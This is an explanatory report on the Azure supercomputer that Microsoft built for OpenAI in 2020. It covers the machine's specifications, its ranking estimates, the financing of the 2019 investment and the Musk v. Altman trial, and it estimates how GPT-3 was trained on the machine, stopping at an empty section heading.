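# The Azure Supercomputer Microsoft Built for OpenAI in 2020

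## What Microsoft built and what made it a dedicated supercomputer

On 19 May 2020, at its annual developer conference, Build, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer for a single customer, the San Francisco artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI. The machine ran inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft said it had 10,000 GPUs, more than 285,000 CPU cores, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. The company also ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and it later said that OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on the machine.

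OpenAI wanted the computer to pursue its long-term goal of artificial general intelligence, which GeekWire described as technology that would match or surpass human abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his staff had learned the limits of each component of a supercomputer and imagined their "dream system", which Microsoft was then able to build.

### Why training takes thousands of GPUs

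A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the single long computation that sets them. The software hides words in a passage, predicts them, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this billions of times. Almost all of the work is adding and multiplying decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does each second.

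A CPU core is a general-purpose processing unit, and a laptop has several. It can do this arithmetic, but only a few operations at a time, while a GPU does thousands in parallel. The V100, the data-centre GPU Nvidia was selling in 2019, peaks at 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a compact format that is fairly coarse but precise enough for training.

Microsoft's own largest language model in May 2020 was too large for one GPU. Its 17 billion parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, fill 34 gigabytes. A V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, and training needs room for other data as well. Engineers get round this with model parallelism, which puts the model's layers on different machines. To save time, they also use data parallelism, in which they run several copies of the model at once, give each a different batch of text, and periodically average the copies into one.

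Both techniques put a heavy load on the network. A GPU that holds the tenth layer must wait for the output of the ninth, and the copies have to exchange a huge quantity of numbers whenever they average. Slow links leave thousands of expensive chips idle. A server could in principle send out all 34 gigabytes of that Microsoft model in about 0.7 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, compared with 2.7 seconds at 100. Microsoft called the OpenAI machine "a single system", which matters because 10,000 GPUs scattered around the world's data centres would have the same peak FLOP/s but be close to useless for one large training run.

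### The published figures and the missing ones

The CPU count is oddly high for the number of GPUs. With 285,000 cores and 10,000 GPUs, the machine had 28.5 cores per GPU. Azure's GPU servers of the period typically held eight GPUs, which would mean 1,250 servers with 228 cores each. The NDv2, the eight-V100 server that Microsoft was then renting to other customers, had 40 cores, according to AIwire's *Microsoft Azure Touts 'Supercomputer-class AI' with Nvidia A100 GPU Instances* (2020).

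An ordinary server also could not hold 228 cores. An update to The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) cited industry sources who identified the CPUs as AMD's second-generation Epyc chips, code-named Rome. The largest Rome chip has 64 cores, and a server normally takes two chips, so it would have at most 128 cores. Even if all 1,250 servers had that many, 125,000 cores would be left over. Many of the cores therefore probably sat in separate servers with no GPUs. This inference assumes eight GPUs per server. With four, there would be 114 cores per server, which two Rome chips could supply.

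OpenAI had a use for CPU-only servers. Much of its best-known earlier work was in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, often in a simulation that runs on CPUs. According to VentureBeat (2020), OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 ran on 128,000 CPU cores and only 256 GPUs, or 500 cores per GPU. To teach a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI used 920 machines with 32 cores each, alongside at least 64 V100 GPUs. Language models need far fewer CPU cores per GPU, because the CPUs mostly read in text and keep the GPUs supplied with data. OpenAI might well have asked for a machine with both CPU-only and GPU servers because it did both kinds of research, but this is a guess.

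Microsoft did not disclose the chip models, location, measured speed or cost in its announcement. When The Register asked for more details, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company could not provide a benchmark speed and had "no information to share" on chip types. OpenAI also had nothing to add.

Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, later identified the GPU model in a set of slides, *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, which described the machine as "10,000 V100 GPUs". The evidence for the AMD processors still comes from the trade press.

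Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI* suggests that the 2020 machine was in Iowa but does not confirm it. After the 2019 partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI began developing a custom training system in Iowa, where Microsoft already had data centres. Katie Mayer, who manages the partnership for OpenAI, described Iowa as the place where the two companies' supercomputing work originated. But the article is mostly about the system behind a later model, GPT-4, and does not identify the earlier machine.

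### What "dedicated" adds

A dedicated supercomputer is one connected system reserved for one customer. The reservation matters here because by 2020 many people could already use a system that qualified as a supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus that has AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. The leader in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 NVIDIA V100 chips, so 277 V100s were enough to qualify. NVIDIA was already advertising up to 800 V100s on one Azure network in *Scalable GPU-Accelerated Supercomputer in the Microsoft Azure Cloud*, which invited customers to "rent an entire AI supercomputer on demand".

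Those customers were drawing on a shared pool. Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia and Microsoft Azure Pitch Rentable Cloud Supercomputers* described how they order as many virtual servers as they need, run their software and shut the servers down when finished. The hardware is then free for someone else. OpenAI's 10,000 GPUs did not go back into the pool. OpenAI also helped design the system, which ordinary cloud customers don't get to do. Mayer attributed the need for custom systems to the difficulty of keeping such large computations reliable and consistent.

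The computer stood in a Microsoft data centre, and Microsoft's engineers managed it. OpenAI did not own it, whereas Eni, the Italian energy company, owned the large V100 machine it installed in 2020. Only OpenAI's own jobs competed for time on the Microsoft machine. Summit belongs to the US government, and Oak Ridge divides its time among many research teams, who apply for a share and wait their turn.

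Microsoft said it had built the supercomputer "exclusively" for OpenAI. In the same announcement, it offered customers who did not need a dedicated supercomputer "the same set of AI accelerators and networks" that powered OpenAI's. These statements are compatible if only the machine itself was exclusive, and the technology inside it was open to everyone. In May 2020, Azure's NDv2 service offered the same GPU as OpenAI's machine but a slower network, and it stopped at 800 GPUs, about a twelfth of what OpenAI had. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft brings NVIDIA GPU-powered supercomputer to Azure* lists each NDv2 server's network link at 100 gigabits per second. OpenAI's servers had four times that.

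OpenAI's fourfold lead in networking over other customers soon reversed. In August 2020, three months after announcing the supercomputer, Microsoft opened a preview of servers for other customers with Nvidia's newer A100 GPU and 1.6 terabits per second of networking, four times what OpenAI's servers had. Microsoft said customers could connect thousands of these GPUs and expect two to three times the performance of V100 systems without any engineering work. OpenAI's remaining advantage was permanent, exclusive use of 10,000 GPUs.

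VentureBeat reported that Microsoft was using the supercomputer for its own research into models that learn across text, images and video, which would mean OpenAI did not have exclusive use of it. VentureBeat probably misread Microsoft's announcement, which described that research but did not connect it to OpenAI's machine.

### Why Microsoft wanted it

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the project to Formula 1, where car makers develop technology that they eventually use in family saloons. He argued that meeting OpenAI's extreme requirements similarly improved the computers, networks and data centres that every Azure customer uses.

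The machine also fit a company-wide programme, AI at Scale, under which Microsoft was training its own Turing language models and putting them into Bing and Office. Microsoft planned to offer the models, the training software and the computing power to Azure customers as a package. According to GeekWire, Microsoft also wanted to look strong in AI because it competes with Amazon and Google for corporate customers.

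Microsoft built the August servers from similar elements after it had built OpenAI's machine, which is some evidence for Scott's account, but not very strong evidence. Google's cloud introduced A100 servers less than two months after the chip's debut, and Azure took about four, so a cloud provider could evidently offer the same chips without first building a machine like OpenAI's. Microsoft may have learned from that machine how to wire thousands of GPUs together and keep them running, but that is much harder to check from outside.

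### The top-five claim

Microsoft's claimed ranking refers to the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of supercomputers ordered by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that involves solving a huge system of linear equations. Owners enter voluntarily. Freedman (2020) pointed out at the time, in *Microsoft Announces Massive AI Supercomputer, Claims Top 5 Ranking*, that Microsoft had not entered this machine, and it did not appear on the June 2020 list. Four years later, Russinovich said that the system would have made the top five "if we'd submitted it", as quoted in Glenn Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*, a compilation of the company's public disclosures. The rank is therefore Microsoft's own estimate, unsupported by a published score.

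The TOP500 list offers a way to check the estimate. VentureBeat put the machine between 38.7 and 100.7 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s), but those figures are the theoretical peaks of the systems thought to rank next to it, and the TOP500 ranks by measured score. AIwire's *Microsoft's AI Supercomputer on Azure* correctly gave the threshold for fifth place as a measured score above 23.5 petaflop/s. 10,000 V100s, with a 64-bit peak of 7.8 trillion FLOP/s each, have a combined theoretical peak of 78 petaflop/s.

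No machine reaches its peak on Linpack, so Summit's measured score is a better guide. Summit used the same GPU and scored 148.60 petaflop/s in TOP500's *November 2019* (2019). That is about 5.4 trillion FLOP/s for each of its 27,648 V100s, so 10,000 V100s at the same efficiency would reach roughly 54 petaflop/s. The same calculation gives 55 petaflop/s using Sierra, a similar machine in California with 17,280 V100s, and 49 using Eni's HPC5, whose core count in TOP500's *June 2020* (2020) implies 7,280 V100s.

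| System | Linpack score (petaflop/s) | Rank, November 2019 | Rank, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku (Japan) | 415.53 | not yet listed | 1 |
| Summit (US) | 148.60 | 1 | 2 |
| Sierra (US) | 94.64 | 2 | 3 |
| Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 93.01 | 3 | 4 |
| Tianhe-2A (China) | 61.44 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI's machine (estimate) | about 54 | would be 5 | would be 6 |
| HPC5 (Italy) | 35.45 | not yet listed | 6 |
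| Frontera (US) | 23.52 | 5 | 8 |

OpenAI's machine would probably have ranked fifth on the list that was current when Microsoft made the claim. It would have fallen behind Frontera only if it ran at less than 44% of Summit's efficiency per GPU. A month later Fugaku entered the list in first place, which by this estimate would have moved OpenAI's machine down to sixth.

That second result is less certain, because scaling from Summit barely counts the extra CPU cores. If they were Rome cores running at 2.25 gigahertz, like those in Nvidia's own supercomputer Selene, they would add around 10 petaflop/s of theoretical peak. A run that used all of them might just have matched Tianhe-2A. Microsoft also limited its claim to "publicly disclosed" systems, which leaves out any undisclosed machines. Pilz and colleagues note that Google, for example, hardly publicises where it deploys its in-house AI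 chips. Microsoft has since entered other Azure machines in the TOP500 ranking, including one from 2023 listed at 561.20 petaflop/s.

Even a confirmed fifth place would be a poor measure of how fast the machine could train a model, because Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic. Many scientific simulations need that precision because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. Training needs much less precision, and a V100 is sixteen times faster at 16 bits than at 64. The 10,000 GPUs therefore have a combined peak of 78 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 1,250 petaflop/s in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training.

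The gaps between machines also change at lower precision. Summit and Sierra, which have more of the same GPU, stay ahead of OpenAI's machine, but Frontera's score came entirely from CPUs, which lack the GPUs' extra speed at lower precision. Fugaku's Linpack score is almost eight times the 54 petaflop/s estimate for OpenAI's machine. For lower-precision arithmetic, TOP500 (2020) gave Fugaku's peak only as "above 1,000" petaflop/s, the same order of magnitude as OpenAI's 1,250.

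A variant of the benchmark, HPL-AI, allows lower precision. FOSSlife's *Japan’s Fugaku System Tops Latest Supercomputer List* reported that Summit reached 550 petaflop/s on it, which is nearly four times Summit's ordinary score. But HPL-AI still has the computer solving equations, and its rules have loopholes. Lockwood's *SC'25 recap* (2025) describes how the owners of ABCI 3.0, a Japanese system, ran HPL-AI's successor at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision and took sixth and tenth place at the same time.

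## The 2019 investment and whether the computer was a payment in kind

In July 2019, ten months before announcing the supercomputer, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft sells computing and OpenAI needed a lot of it, so the investment may have been mostly in kind, with OpenAI receiving the use of a machine rather than money. The split between money and computing affects how freely OpenAI could spend the $1 billion and how much the deal cost Microsoft.

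Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and cautioned that the latest exhibits were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

### Four ways to pay for a laboratory's computing

A cloud company can fund a laboratory's compute (the processing capacity used to train or run AI models) in at least four ways:

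- It can donate the computing or sell it at a discount.
- It can issue cloud credits, which are prepaid entitlements that work only on its own cloud.
- It can invest cash, which the laboratory then spends on the investor's cloud.
- It can build a machine for the laboratory, which ties up the company's own capital before any work has run.

Deals often mix these. OpenAI's early deals were discounts, sometimes given as credits. According to a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million. That month Altman told Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years.

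The $50 million "donation" was probably a discount. In emails that GeekWire reported separately, Microsoft proposed to provide $60 million of credits for $10 million, a difference of $50 million at commercial prices. Supplying the computing may have cost Microsoft much less. Microsoft also wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure, but dropped that condition after Musk and Altman objected. The final price is unclear, because a later message reportedly put OpenAI's payment at $50 million, which doesn't fit the other accounts.

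In June 2017 Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest GPUs for OpenAI's Dota 2 project. If each server held several GPUs, this would have been a larger machine than the one Microsoft built in 2020. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would help Azure and the scale would force useful improvements, but he told Nadella in an email that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it". The public version of the email omits the cost. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

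OpenAI asked Microsoft again in January 2018, this time for an additional $35–50 million in Azure credits. Microsoft's Xbox division liked the idea of using OpenAI's methods in games but wouldn't pay for the credits, according to PC Gamer. Nadella complained that Microsoft was only "renting/discounting" hardware and learning nothing from OpenAI that it could use in its own work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He also worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon if Microsoft refused, Windows Central reported.

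### What the companies agreed in July 2019

By 2019 OpenAI could offer investors a share of future profits, which it could not do in those earlier negotiations. In March it had created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors but capped their returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft's $1 billion went to this arm.

Microsoft (2019) and OpenAI (2019) described the main exchange when they announced the deal. Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI would move its services to Azure, where the two companies would jointly develop new supercomputing technology. OpenAI would license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market. In these announcements, neither company specified a particular machine or said who would pay for one.

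Later disclosures revealed some of the terms. Microsoft had an option to invest a second billion, according to GeekWire. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the partnership's contracts to decide whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) says the 2019 agreements initially made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising the partnership's new technologies. Microsoft could also appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but never did. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that Microsoft's stake was significant but not a majority.

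### Cash or credits

SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft teams up with OpenAI in new $1B artificial intelligence partnership* (2019) quotes Brockman calling Microsoft's investment a "cash investment", in reply to speculation that much of it would be Azure services. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft and OpenAI deal fuels AI products, services on Azure*, a Microsoft spokesman said that none of the money would take the form of Azure credits, but declined to say what form it would take.

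Altman told the New York Times that most of the money would go toward computing. The investment could still have been in cash, since OpenAI could receive the money and pay most of it back to Microsoft to use Azure. Kahn pointed out two days after the announcement that some of the cash might return to Microsoft this way.

Most reports that Microsoft paid in computing came later and covered the whole partnership. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that much of Microsoft's funding of OpenAI came through Azure credits. Microsoft had by then invested more than $13 billion, and the 2019 deal was less than 8% of that, so the later rounds could have included large amounts of credits even if the first had none. The two statements made at the time of the 2019 deal are better evidence of how Microsoft paid for it.

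The BNN Bloomberg article was about a study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator. The FTC had ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents about their partnerships. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the deals required AI laboratories to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The report called this "circular spending" and concluded that the cloud companies were, to a significant extent, in effect investing by providing computing. At least one cloud company had said publicly that its cloud contracts were separate from its investments, but internal documents suggested that several might see the two as linked.

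The FTC's published text describes the size of OpenAI's commitment only as "billions", citing press reports, and has no breakdown for 2019.

According to the CMA decision, the companies' 2023 contract required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them. If the 2019 contract worked the same way, OpenAI bought time on the first machine with money that Microsoft had invested. But the CMA describes this obligation only for the 2023 contract.

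Microsoft and OpenAI have not disclosed how much of the $1 billion investment OpenAI spent on Azure, or who paid for the machine. Microsoft most likely financed the hardware and charged OpenAI to use it. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified in 2026 that the company's total spending related to OpenAI was above $100 billion. GeekWire reported that this included Azure infrastructure and hosting costs as well as the $13 billion of investment commitments. Microsoft therefore seems to have paid for infrastructure on top of its investment, at least over the partnership as a whole.

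On this reading, the 2019 deal was a cash investment that worked partly like a payment in kind. The exclusivity clause prevented OpenAI from buying computing from Amazon or Google, so the money it spent on computing worked much like Azure credits. The rest was ordinary cash, and OpenAI had large expenses that credits could not cover, such as salaries. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, had earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to Kahn.

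### What circular spending costs the investor

Suppose a cloud company invests 100 in a laboratory, which spends 80 on the company's cloud and 20 on salaries. The company has paid out 100, earned 80 in cloud revenue and acquired shares with a nominal price of 100. The shares have therefore cost it 20 plus whatever it spends supplying the computing.

| Cost of supplying the computing | Profit or loss on the cloud contract | Net cost of the shares |
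|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 | 70 |
| 80 | 0 | 100 |
| 110 | −30 | 130 |

The cost could be as low as 10 if the chips would otherwise sit idle and the investor pays for little more than electricity. It could be 80 if another customer would have paid full price for the same chips, because the investor gives up that sale. It could exceed 80 if the laboratory gets a steep discount. In that case the investor contributes something in kind, since the laboratory receives computing it hasn't fully paid for. The FTC found that some laboratories' discounts were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones, though its published text doesn't name the companies.

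The table would be the same with credits. An investor that provides 20 in cash and 80 in credits also pays 20 plus the cost of providing the service. The choice between cash and credits therefore matters less to the investor than that cost.

Microsoft's cost of supplying OpenAI is not public. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build a second supercomputer for its own use alongside OpenAI's, and that serving OpenAI took scarce computing away from Microsoft's own AI teams. If so, Microsoft had another valuable use for the chips and did not get its OpenAI shares especially cheaply.

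Circular spending also limits the investor's loss if the laboratory fails. With a supply cost of 50, the investor in the example would lose 70 instead of 100 and keep any hardware it had built. One cloud company, whose name the FTC redacted, noted in an internal document that it could use or resell such infrastructure if its partner defaulted.

### What Microsoft wanted

Microsoft's main motive was fear of Google. Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019) is an email exchange that first became public in the Google antitrust case, so its release did not depend on Musk's choice of exhibits. Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been "highly dismissive" of the leading laboratories' work when they were competing at games. He changed his mind when they used the infrastructure from that work to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

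His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft knew the design but needed about six months to train its own version, because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had built the model at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and work on larger models. Scott wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

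Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. According to GeekWire, they warned in a June 2019 memo that building a comparable programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". They also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Google already had such a customer in its own researchers. Zander had made a similar point in 2017, though he thought the price was too high at the time. Joint development also addressed Nadella's 2018 complaint, because Microsoft's engineers would learn from the work.

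The companies built their first supercomputer within six months of the deal, according to GeekWire. By May 2020 Microsoft had also trained its own 17-billion-parameter model, fifty times the size of BERT-large. Microsoft's infrastructure had clearly improved, although this doesn't show how much OpenAI contributed.

Gates objected to the investment and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft to "just do our own" AI. Nadella said he and Scott went ahead because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. The BERT episode also counts against Gates's plan, at least in the short term, because Microsoft's own teams had struggled with a fairly small model.

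Hood was more interested in cloud sales than in OpenAI's profits. In July 2019 she wrote that the cap on investors' returns was larger than 90% of public companies, so she doubted it was much of a constraint. Even so, she expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed Microsoft's capped return.

Her forecast is hard to judge because Microsoft and OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. Microsoft's stake was then 27% of a company valued at $500 billion, or about $135 billion on paper. The Information, as cited by GeekWire, put Microsoft's total OpenAI-related revenue from 2023 to 2025 at more than $30 billion. OpenAI has also committed to spending $250 billion on Azure. That would exceed the paper value of the stake, but it is revenue, out of which Microsoft will have to pay for the computing.

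### Influence over OpenAI

The investment also gave Microsoft a say in how OpenAI was run. An OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and dissolution, that needed approval from a majority of the investors in OpenAI LP, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions alone. This is consistent with Brockman's statement that Microsoft didn't own a majority, because votes depended on the money contributed.

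Musk's lawyers argued that these rights amounted to control. Wetter replied that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. That is relevant, but a company with a veto can get much of what it wants in negotiations without using it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed Microsoft's consent, and a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the outcome. The resulting agreement gave Microsoft its 27% stake and the Azure commitment, but Microsoft gave up some of its rights as a cloud supplier.

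The CMA agreed with Microsoft's acknowledgement that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, such as the ability to block a company's policies. It did not find de facto control, which is the ability to determine those policies, partly because OpenAI had found new investors and other sources of computing. The CMA also concluded that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing, which suggests that being OpenAI's only supplier gave Microsoft power beyond its formal veto.

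### The end of exclusivity and the trial

Microsoft's position as sole supplier weakened in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft allowed OpenAI to get new computing capacity elsewhere, as long as Microsoft had the first chance to provide it. It also let OpenAI build more capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. Microsoft gave up this right of first refusal in the restructuring of October 2025. Six days after that deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

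Another renegotiation, announced as the Musk trial began in spring 2026, let OpenAI offer its products on any cloud. Microsoft kept a licence to OpenAI's technology that runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

At the trial, Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He sought up to $134 billion. His lawyers relied on a March 2018 email in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Scott testified that he had been thinking of his friend Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and later learned that Hoffman was investing in the for-profit arm.

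On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", and The Decoder (2026) reported that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

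## How GPT-3 was trained on the machine

On 28 May 2020, nine days after Microsoft announced the supercomputer, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The paper states that all the models it describes were trained on V100 GPUs on "part of a high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft", but it does not name the cluster.

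### Was it this machine?

Microsoft identified the machine in September 2020, when it announced its licence to GPT-3. It referred to the supercomputer it had unveiled in May and said that GPT-3 "is trained on Azure's AI supercomputer". Kevin Scott and Mark Russinovich repeated this at the Build conference in 2024, in remarks that Lockwood collected.

These statements all come from Microsoft, which was selling Azure as a place to train large models. They are still convincing because the machine fits Brown and colleagues' description, and Lockwood's list of Microsoft's disclosed supercomputers includes no other system built with V100s.

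The dates are also consistent with GPT-3 having been trained on the machine. Based on the timing GeekWire reported, the machine was ready by about late January 2020, six months after the deal and at least 18 weeks before the GPT-3 paper came out. Russinovich dated the machine to 2019 and Scott to 2020, perhaps because the companies finished it around the turn of the year or installed it in stages.

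OpenAI almost certainly trained GPT-3 on this machine, but neither company has published when the training run started and ended or how many GPUs it used.

### The size of the run

The amount of arithmetic is much better documented. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from other web text, books and Wikipedia. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token:

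6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The 6 comes from the software's two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. In the backward pass, the software works out how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. This takes twice as much arithmetic, or four more FLOPs, because the software calculates how the error depends on each layer's intermediate results as well as on its parameters.

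The formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another, which typically adds less than 10% to the total. Brown and colleagues got 3.14 × 10²³ because they used the unrounded parameter count, 174.6 billion.

GPT-3's training compute can also be expressed as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at a steady 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. BERT-large, the Google model that took Microsoft six months to reproduce, needed about 6 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which together took about 516 petaflop/s-days, or about a seventh of the main run.

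### Speed and duration

At the 10,000 GPUs' combined peak of 1,250 petaflop/s, the main run would have taken 2.9 days. It actually took far longer, because no real computation keeps thousands of GPUs at their peak. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, worked mostly at Google, but OpenAI gave them its own measurements. Each V100 averaged 24.6 trillion FLOP/s while training GPT-3. Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a real computation achieves, was therefore 24.6 ÷ 125, or about 20%. With 10,000 GPUs at that speed, the duration is:

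3.14 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (10,000 × 24.6 trillion FLOP/s) ≈ 1.28 million seconds ≈ 14.8 days

The peak is the speed a GPU would reach if it did nothing but multiply 16-bit matrices. In practice it also does slower kinds of arithmetic, moves data in and out of memory, and waits for other GPUs.

Even so, 20% of peak was low compared with the four large Google language models in the same study, which ran at 28% to 39% on Google's own chips. NVIDIA later reported that 1,024 of its A100 GPUs could train a model of GPT-3's size in just over a month. Matching that time at OpenAI's speed would take more than 4,000 V100s. The A100's peak speed is only 2.5 times the V100's, so much of the improvement must have come from better software and faster connections.

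### Energy

OpenAI measured 330 watts per GPU, including the GPU's share of the server's CPUs, memory, fans and network hardware. That comes to 3.3 megawatts for 10,000 GPUs. The data centre used another 10%, mainly for cooling and power delivery, which brings the total to 3.63 megawatts. Over 354.6 hours (about 14.8 days), the run would have consumed 1,287 megawatt-hours.

An earlier estimate of the energy used, 189 megawatt-hours, was only a seventh of this. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, had no measured speed, so they assumed that every GPU ran at a peak of 130 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, the run would have taken 28,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one GPU working for a day). At the measured speed, it took about 148,000. Most of the difference between the two energy estimates comes from this difference in speed, and most of the rest comes from the paper's lower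 figure for power, 250 watts per GPU.

Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about three times as much as a passenger jet's round trip between San Francisco and New York. This figure is less reliable than the energy figure because they used average emissions for US electricity instead of data from the local grid.

### How many GPUs did OpenAI use?

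The well-known figure of 14.8 days for training GPT-3 depends on OpenAI having used all 10,000 GPUs, and there is little evidence that it did. Patterson and colleagues list the V100's speed and power use, the total amount of computation and the data center's energy overhead as things OpenAI measured, but they don't list the number of GPUs. In an appendix, they explain that an NVIDIA press release "suggests" 10,000.

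They were probably referring to NVIDIA's *OpenAI Presents GPT-3, a 175 Billion Parameters Language Model*. The post quotes the GPT-3 paper's phrase "part of" a cluster and then, separately, Microsoft's description of the 10,000-GPU machine. It does not claim that GPT-3 used the whole machine.

Patterson and colleagues knew the number was uncertain, but it hardly mattered for their purpose. Half as many GPUs would take twice as long and use the same energy. It matters a great deal for the duration:

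| GPUs used | Share of the machine | Duration of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 14.8 days |
| 5,000 | 50% | 29.5 days |
| 2,500 | 25% | 59 days |
| 1,200 | 12% | 123 days |

If the run began in late January, the bottom row is close to the minimum number of GPUs, since a run on that many would have ended only days before the paper came out. OpenAI also needed time to test the model and write the 75-page paper, so it probably used more. If the run began earlier, OpenAI could have used fewer.

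At the upper end, "part of" a cluster implies that the run used fewer than 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI had other uses for the rest. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), an account of the software that managed its clusters, describes research teams that had separate allocations and ran small experiments as well as models like GPT-3. A run of one to two months on 2,500 to 5,000 GPUs would fit all this evidence, but this is only a plausible range.

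### Splitting the model

GPT-3 was too large for one GPU. Its 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 350 gigabytes, about eleven times a V100's memory.

Training takes several times more memory than storing the parameters alone. For each parameter, the software also stores a gradient, which indicates how to change it, and two numbers used by Adam, the method OpenAI used to update the parameters. If the parameter and these three numbers take two bytes each, the total is 1,400 gigabytes, or the memory of 44 V100s, not counting the intermediate results of the calculation.

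Brown and colleagues split the model in two ways. The first, tensor parallelism, divides the work within a layer. Most of that work is multiplying by very large matrices, so each GPU can hold a slice of a matrix and calculate part of the answer. The GPUs then have to combine their parts before the next step. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each needs at least one exchange in each direction, so every passage of text requires at least 192 exchanges. Engineers usually keep this traffic inside a server, where the links are fastest. For a later model with 530 billion parameters, Microsoft described splitting each layer across the eight GPUs of one server and spreading the layers over 35 servers.

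The second way, called pipeline parallelism, spreads the layers over servers. It needs much less communication, because each server only passes on the output of its last layer. In GPT-3, that output is 12,288 numbers for each of the 2,048 tokens in a passage, or about 50 megabytes. A 400-gigabit link can carry it in a thousandth of a second.

The drawback is that the later servers sit idle at the start of each batch and the early ones at its end. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) calls these idle periods "bubbles". Engineers shrink them by cutting the batch into small pieces, so each server can start on the next piece as soon as it passes on the previous one.

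### Splitting the data

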